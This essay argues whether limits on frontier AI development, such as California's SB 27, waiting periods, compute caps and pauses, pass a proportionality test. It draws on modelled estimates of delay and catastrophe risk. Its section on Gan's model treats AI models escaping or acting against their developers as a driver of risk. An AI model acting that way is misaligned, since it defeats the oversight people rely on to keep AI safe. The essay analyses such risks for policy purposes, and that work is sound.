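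Even without a law limiting AI development, the state coerces some people on developers' behalf. If the young person walked into a data centre and switched off a dangerous training run, the police would arrest her. This weakens a reply open to defenders of the test, that only coercion needs justifying and nobody is coerced without such a law. "Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State" (Robert Hale, 1923) argues that the state coerces people whenever it enforces property rights. Developers rely on laws that protect their chips, contracts and trade secrets. If those laws had to be justified to everyone as they apply to a dangerous training run, the young person could reject them.

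Gaus justified the most basic rights first, including rights against bodily harm, and then worked out property rights consistent with them. That order helps the young person. Even the sceptical head of a laboratory wants protection from a reckless rival, a drunk driver and a neighbour who stores explosives, so she has good reason to prefer a general rule against seriously endangering other people to having no such rule.

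Once she accepts the general rule, she can no longer defeat a limit on AI just by preferring not to have one. She can still argue that her models are not dangerous enough to fall under the limit, or that it goes further than the danger requires. But these are arguments about how to apply a rule she has reason to want, and a court or legislature could decide against her.

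## Whether a less burdensome rule would do as well

A developer who accepts a general rule against endangering people can still complain that a particular limit is harsher than the danger requires. Courts in Germany, Canada and the European Union judge such complaints by a proportionality test. The law must have a legitimate aim and help achieve it. There must be no milder rule that would achieve it equally well, and the burden must be in proportion to the gain.

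A case about blackcurrant liqueur shows how a court looks for a milder rule. West Germany required fruit liqueurs on sale to contain at least 25 per cent alcohol, which kept out the French Cassis de Dijon, at 15 to 20 per cent. The government argued, among other things, that weaker drinks could mislead customers. In 1979 the European Court of Justice ruled that a label stating the strength would deal with that problem, so Germany could not keep the French liqueur out.

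American courts are more lenient and, for most economic laws, ask only whether a legislature could rationally have expected the law to serve a legitimate purpose. A developer therefore probably couldn't defeat SB 27 by pointing to a milder rule that would work as well. But whether such a rule exists is still a good guide to what a legislature owes developers, because nobody has a reason to accept an extra burden that makes no one safer.

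SB 27 easily passes the first step. According to Senator Josh Becker's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, the aim is to ensure that "AI safety keeps pace with innovation". The second step is harder, because a delay serves that aim only if people use the time to make AI safer. The third depends on how the legislature describes its aim. If the stated aim is a year's delay, testing can't achieve it by definition, but if the aim is to reduce danger, the legislature has to compare how far each rule would do so.

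### Six rules compared

Most published estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Project, which models how quickly AI could automate its own research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delay from waiting periods and from Anthropic's decision to put off a training run by six weeks. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a compute cap.

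| Rule | Burden on developers | Expected delay | Risk reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Staff time, outside access, and a halt if a model fails | None unless a model fails | Only dangers that tests can detect |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Researchers can't use the newest model | About 2 months to fully automated AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Depends on how people use a few months |
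| Tax on research compute | A payment that grows with research | Unknown, because it depends on how developers respond | Unknown |
| 15 per cent cap on research compute | Loss of most research compute | About a year (Larsen and Dean) | Probably too little on its own (Larsen and Dean) |
| Six-week halt to a large training run | The run starts late, but other research continues | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) | Very little |
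| Global ban | The end of frontier development | Decades, or for ever | Most of it, if the ban holds |

Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that the delay is short because researchers carry on with the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the newest one. The estimates assume that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls a generous assumption.

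A six-week training halt delays AI even less because developers do most of their research outside the big training runs. felipecalerof, in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, estimates that final training runs use about a tenth of research compute, though that figure rests mainly on data from one laboratory in one year. Lifland thinks the two-to-three-day estimate is slightly too low, but still expects a 14-day wait to delay AI more if a developer kept it up while AI automated research. A legislature that wanted a short delay would therefore have little reason to choose a six-week ban on training.

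Simple arithmetic gives a rough check on the estimate for the cap. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute to make its models more capable. Under a 15 per cent cap, it would need 4.3 times as much total compute to do as much research as it does now. If compute doubles every six months, reaching that level takes about 12.6 months, so the company's research would run about a year behind. If compute doubled only once a year, the gap would be just over two years. The delay therefore depends on how fast developers can buy chips, which the cap does not limit.

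The answer also depends on how much AI progress needs extra compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, study the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. They derive that this length must grow in proportion to the growth of compute. However, their model assumes that AI cannot keep speeding up its own software research without more chips. If it could, a limit on compute would probably slow progress less than their result suggests.

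A tax lets developers decide which research is worth paying for, but one high enough to cut research from 64 per cent of compute to 15 could leave a developer worse off than a cap would. The developer would lose the same research and also pay tax on the rest, so the tax would be milder only if the government returned the money. A tax also makes the cost to industry easier to predict than a cap does, but makes the amount of research harder to predict. felipecalerof favours taxes for harms that grow smoothly, such as lost jobs, and caps for catastrophes that might begin suddenly at some level of capability.

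Mandatory testing is the mildest rule in the table, and it may be enough for some dangers. If legislators worried only that customers would use a model for cyberattacks, they could require tests before release and leave research alone. Such tests would not protect against a model that escaped during training, or against a danger the tests missed.

Some critics think that none of the milder rules would be nearly enough. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that the driver has to stop. If he is right, a short waiting period fails the second step of the test, since it burdens developers without making anyone much safer. But unlike stopping a car, a long halt to AI development would harm patients waiting for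 treatment.

The last step of the test must therefore compare each rule with the next mildest one. Replacing a 60-day waiting period with a 15 per cent cap would add about eight months of delay. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and surviving to a safe launch is nearly all that matters. The extra delay would then have to lower the risk by about 0.4 percentage points to benefit the average person, and by 5.8 points to benefit someone with a 10 per cent yearly chance of dying. A legislature could plausibly promise the first reduction, but it would need strong evidence to promise the second.

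### When a pause only adds danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models what a developer gains from waiting. The model covers the period from when AI can fully automate software engineering to when it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk that people permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and most experts put the risk far lower.

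Danger comes from two sources in this model. A model that already exists might escape or act against its developers, and that danger grows with every month people spend at its level of capability. Creating a stronger model is also dangerous, by an amount that depends on how far capability rises and not on how quickly. Safety research reduces both dangers. In symbols, the danger per month is

λ = (h + kv)e^(−S),

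where h is the monthly danger from the current model, k is the danger of each unit of progress, v is the speed of progress and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up λ over the whole period gives a total H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.386, which gives 75 per cent.

Suppose a developer pauses for a year, learns nothing about safety, and resumes with the same compute. During the pause v is zero, so new models add no danger, but the existing one is still dangerous. Afterwards the developer takes every step it would have taken anyway, at the same speed, so the pause has only added a year of exposure to the existing model.

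The result can change when compute keeps growing. In Gan's scenario compute doubles every six months, so a developer that waits a year has four times as many chips when it resumes. It then spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous levels. A year's pause at the start adds 0.028 to H during the wait and subtracts 0.201 afterwards. Even though nobody has learned anything, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent.

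The same pause would do harm if it came after month 12.8 of the 18. After that point the existing model is so much more dangerous that a year of exposure to it adds more risk than the faster finish removes.

Growing compute has this benefit only if a fast series of improvements is no more dangerous than a slow one. That is doubtful, because people need time to notice that one model has gone wrong before they use it to build the next. Gan acknowledges that if danger rises more than proportionally with speed, the rush after a pause could add risk.

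The better justification for a pause is normally that researchers learn during it. Let m be the knowledge they gain each month, A the danger still ahead, and w the danger from each month of pausing. If the developer later resumes exactly as before, another month of pause reduces the total danger when mA > w. At the start, A is large and the existing model is fairly safe, so waiting is worthwhile. With the usual amount of safety research, it stops being worthwhile at month 15.9.

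In the main scenario, a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, and a year's pause at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan chose 8.3 per cent to make the model match the AI Futures Project's estimate of 40 per cent, so the result is not evidence that a pause would work so well. But the proportions carry over to smaller risks, so with the same research productivity, the pause would cut a 5 per cent risk to about 1.9 per cent.

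Gan's model also helps to identify the source of a disagreement with Bostrom, who thinks a pause does the most good late. If what people learn from early models fully protects them from later ones, Gan finds that a year's pause devoted to safety research should start at once, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent. If instead safety research becomes three times as productive over time and half of what people learn early stops applying, the best time to start is month 9.2. Starting then leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for starting at once.

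A rule that slows development mainly in its last stages can therefore burden developers less but leave everyone else worse off. Gan tests a 21-month lag on the models used for research, long enough to delay development by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, the lag raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because people spend longer living with the most dangerous models. Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, which work much like a cap, raise it by 5.4 points. Nobody has proposed a 21-month lag, and a 60-day one would do far less harm, but legislators shouldn't assume that every delay makes people safer.

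### How better algorithms weaken a threshold

Many AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, and California's existing frontier AI law both set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less compute than that. A rule that covered only models above 10^26 operations would have missed them.

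backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum post, calls this very bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply points out that Kaplan's statement covers most of the year's models, so the largest may have used more. That is a fair correction, but it does not help a regulator who wants to catch the others.

Legislators can lower the compute threshold. AB 1, the testing bill introduced alongside SB 27, would lower California's to 10^25, as Mowshowitz notes. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every eight months, as Carlsmith assumes, they would offset a tenfold cut in about 27 months. A developer could then match the performance of a model that takes 10^26 to train today without crossing the new threshold.

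The treaty draft lets people keep the equivalent of 16 H100 chips without monitoring. At 40 per cent efficiency, those chips would take about 500 years to perform 10^26 operations. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for the same result every eight months, six years of progress would cut the time to about a year. The draft restricts research to prevent this, but a halt lasting decades would have to hold back algorithms for far longer than six years.

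If legislators leave the threshold alone, it restrains less each year, but if they keep lowering it, the law will cover start-ups and university departments that pose little danger compared with the leading laboratories.

SB 27's exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP already has this problem. Lifland and colleagues think a new model below that line can probably outperform the older, larger models still available under a lag of several months. A large developer could use the small model for its research and ignore the lag. They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Legislators could do that only for companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and leave small developers exempt.

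A limit on perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggested, avoids counting compute but has a similar gap. Kaplan points out that the score reflects only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows, in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer at the limit could keep making its model more capable in that second stage.

### Checking how developers use their chips

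A cap on research compute doesn't weaken in the same way, because it covers both small and large models, provided the law has no exemption like SB 27's. But it is harder to check, because a training run is one enormous job, while research consists of thousands of smaller ones that a developer could label as something else.

Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every job on their chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to verify. In the full version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent, even if companies tried to cheat. If that meant six points of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15 per cent for research, the legal limit, could be using 21 per cent, which is 40 per cent more than the law allowed.

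When sorting jobs, Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let any real capabilities research go uncounted. This makes the cap harder to evade, but it also restricts work that endangers nobody, which raises a question of fairness. They accept a more complicated definition partly so that companies can still use their remaining compute for safety. The proportionality test supports that choice, because a simpler rule that counted all of a company's work would be easier to enforce but would stop research that the public wants.

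### Whether leading firms would write the rule for themselves

David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Sacks thought the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. Amodei acknowledges in his September essay that his support for regulation has led to accusations of capture. Dave Karpf criticizes the essay for a different reason, which is that he objects to an industry policing itself.

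SB 27 is a poor example of what Sacks feared. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that it targets the five fastest-moving laboratories, and small start-ups fall far below its $1 billion spending threshold. As felipecalerof notes, a cap that binds only the leaders lets those behind them catch up.

This reply doesn't settle how the rule treats the large companies themselves. A cap set as a share of compute suits a developer with many customers, and letting developers choose how to measure their compute suits one with many kinds of chip. A company that helped to write the bill could push for either feature while truthfully saying that the bill restrained it too. The spending line also creates an odd incentive, because a company whose spending rises from $999 million to $1,001 million takes on the whole burden. felipecalerof's tax, which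 would start above a certain amount of compute and rise gradually towards a hard cap, would treat companies near the line more evenly.

In 1958, Germany's constitutional court struck down a Bavarian restriction that allowed new pharmacies only if they would be viable and would not seriously harm nearby pharmacies. The court held that the state could protect public health by milder means, and that shielding established businesses from competition could never justify such a limit. A legislature could apply the same reasoning to an AI bill. It should remove any clause that helps the leading laboratories if it can't explain how the clause makes anyone safer.

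Karpf's worry is strongest after a law passes, because regulators will need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work at the laboratories or hope to. A rule based on a simple count of compute gives those people less room to favour a former employer than one that requires them to judge whether a model is safe.

### What officials could do with the power

An official with the power to stop a training run could use it to punish a developer that criticised the government, or to win favourable terms for the army. This danger grows the more a rule depends on official judgement.

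Rules based on risk depend most on the government being competent and acting in good faith. Lifland and colleagues, in their August proposals for domestic rules, think the ideal regime would have independent assessors estimate each company's risk and would set a maximum, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month. They concede that this would be more vulnerable to malice or incompetence in government than simpler limits, because the estimates are subjective. A compute cap is safer in this respect, because an official can't easily find that two companies with identical records have used different shares of their compute.

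Even so, SB 27 gives officials a lot of discretion. Focal News reports that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. That would let the state respond to new evidence, but a developer planning a two-year project could not know how much research the law would allow by the end of it.

Other proposals would give governments much more power. The bill described in Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 and, until then, spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Spreading power would make it harder for one government to control the technology, but it would also give inspectors more places to watch.

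Amodei wants governments to be able to block models, but through "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak, but still supports the power because the alternative is to let companies judge the risks of their own work. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to decide, but it doesn't excuse officials from explaining their decisions.

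### Ways a pause can backfire

Gan notes that Bostrom's list of ways a pause can backfire includes a compute overhang, meaning unused chips and methods that build up while a rule holds development back and that developers can use all at once when it ends. felipecalerof criticises six-month training pauses on these grounds, because chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause and AI then catches up faster than it would otherwise have advanced. If this faster progress comes when AI is becoming dangerous, people have less time to study it than if there had been no pause.

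In Gan's model, the same rush reduces the danger when safety research achieves nothing. The two accounts differ about how much people learn from time spent near dangerous AI. People should get through that time quickly if they learn nothing from it, but stretch it out if that is when they learn most. felipecalerof thinks people do learn most then, and so prefers a gradual slowdown that lasts through the dangerous period to a complete stop before it. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible in order to negotiate an international agreement, a reason that holds even if the pause isn't the best time for research.

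Slowing down when AI is close to dangerous has its own risks. While developers hold a powerful model and study it, thieves have longer to steal it. As the overhang grows, more companies and countries become able to break the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. felipecalerof also mentions that a government given the power to slow AI might use it when another policy would work better. Bostrom warns that a pause may never end.

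The overhang is a problem mainly for temporary pauses, and the failure to end for permanent ones. A long-lasting cap that rises steadily reduces both problems, because developers keep using some of the new chips and methods and can see when the limit will stop restricting them. But it allows AI to become more dangerous in the meantime.

### Terms that would make a limit easier to accept

A legislature can answer some of these objections by adding terms to the rule.

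| Objection | Term that answers it | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| The rule will last longer than the danger | An expiry date, unless the legislature votes to renew | The rule may end while the danger remains |
| Officials will keep raising their demands | Published conditions for lifting the rule | Developers may never meet them |
| An official may act from spite or by mistake | A right of appeal | The decision may come too late |
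| The rule favours some companies | The same terms for every developer that creates the same danger | The same terms can burden companies unequally |
| Regulators may serve the industry or the government | Review by independent experts who publish their findings | Few experts have no ties to either |

An expiry date and a condition for lifting the rule can conflict. If the rule has an expiry date, developers know how long they will wait, but nobody knows how safe AI will be by then. Keeping the rule until AI reaches a publicly known level of safety avoids that problem but makes the length of the wait uncertain. In Gan's scenario, a limit on monthly danger delays development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as expected, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

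Gan works out when a regulator could promise both. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. If a developer devotes all its compute to safety, each halving takes about 2.9 months and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. Allowing a year's delay on top of the original 18 months gives researchers 30 months. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if research is less than 57 per cent as productive as expected (17.2/30 = 0.57).

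Better evidence about safety research would make the rule less burdensome and more credible. If a regulator can rule out safety research being less productive than expected, customers lose 4.1 per cent of the value they would get from AI services over five years under the least burdensome policy that Gan finds. If the research might be only 69 per cent as productive as expected, they lose 13 per cent when both promises are kept. A law that made developers publish what their safety research achieves could therefore reduce the burden on everyone.

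Until that evidence exists, a legislature has to decide which promise matters more. It can reasonably choose the expiry date for a 60-day waiting period, because little is lost if the rule ends too soon and the legislature can renew it. The choice matters more for the moratorium in the California package, which KTVU describes as temporary. If the moratorium ended on a fixed date regardless of what researchers had found, developers could wait it out with their new chips ready. A safer design would name the tests a developer must pass, let any developer that passed them resume early, and require a public vote to continue the moratorium beyond a set period.

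felipecalerof suggests two ways to leave officials less discretion. A law could tighten or loosen a limit automatically when some measure crosses a published line, or it could set a schedule in advance that applies unless someone overrides it. Either would make SB 27's quarterly changes more predictable. A developer could also earn a higher cap by showing that its work was safe, which would give it a reason to spend money on safety and would answer the complaint that careful companies bear the same burden as careless ones.

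Appeals have to be quick to be useful. A court that took three months to hear a challenge to a 60-day wait would rule after the wait had ended. If the regulator has blocked a training run, the court could hear the case within a few weeks and keep the block in place until it rules, since it can compensate a developer for a short delay but can't reverse a catastrophe. The regulator should have to produce the evidence for its decision, and some of the hearing might have to be private to protect the developer's secrets.

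An equally applied limit has to cover projects that a government runs or pays for. A military laboratory that trains the same model creates the same danger, and a company has little reason to accept a limit that the state itself ignores. The rule can differ where the danger differs. Exempting a small start-up is fair if its research can't endanger many people, but not if a large company can move its own research there to avoid the cap.

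Independent review should start when the rule does. Under SB 27, outside checks on companies' reports would start 18 months after the cap, and Lifland and colleagues say the regulator would have no power to audit the reports in the meantime. Until then, a company could lie in its reports to avoid the research cuts that its honest rivals would have to make.
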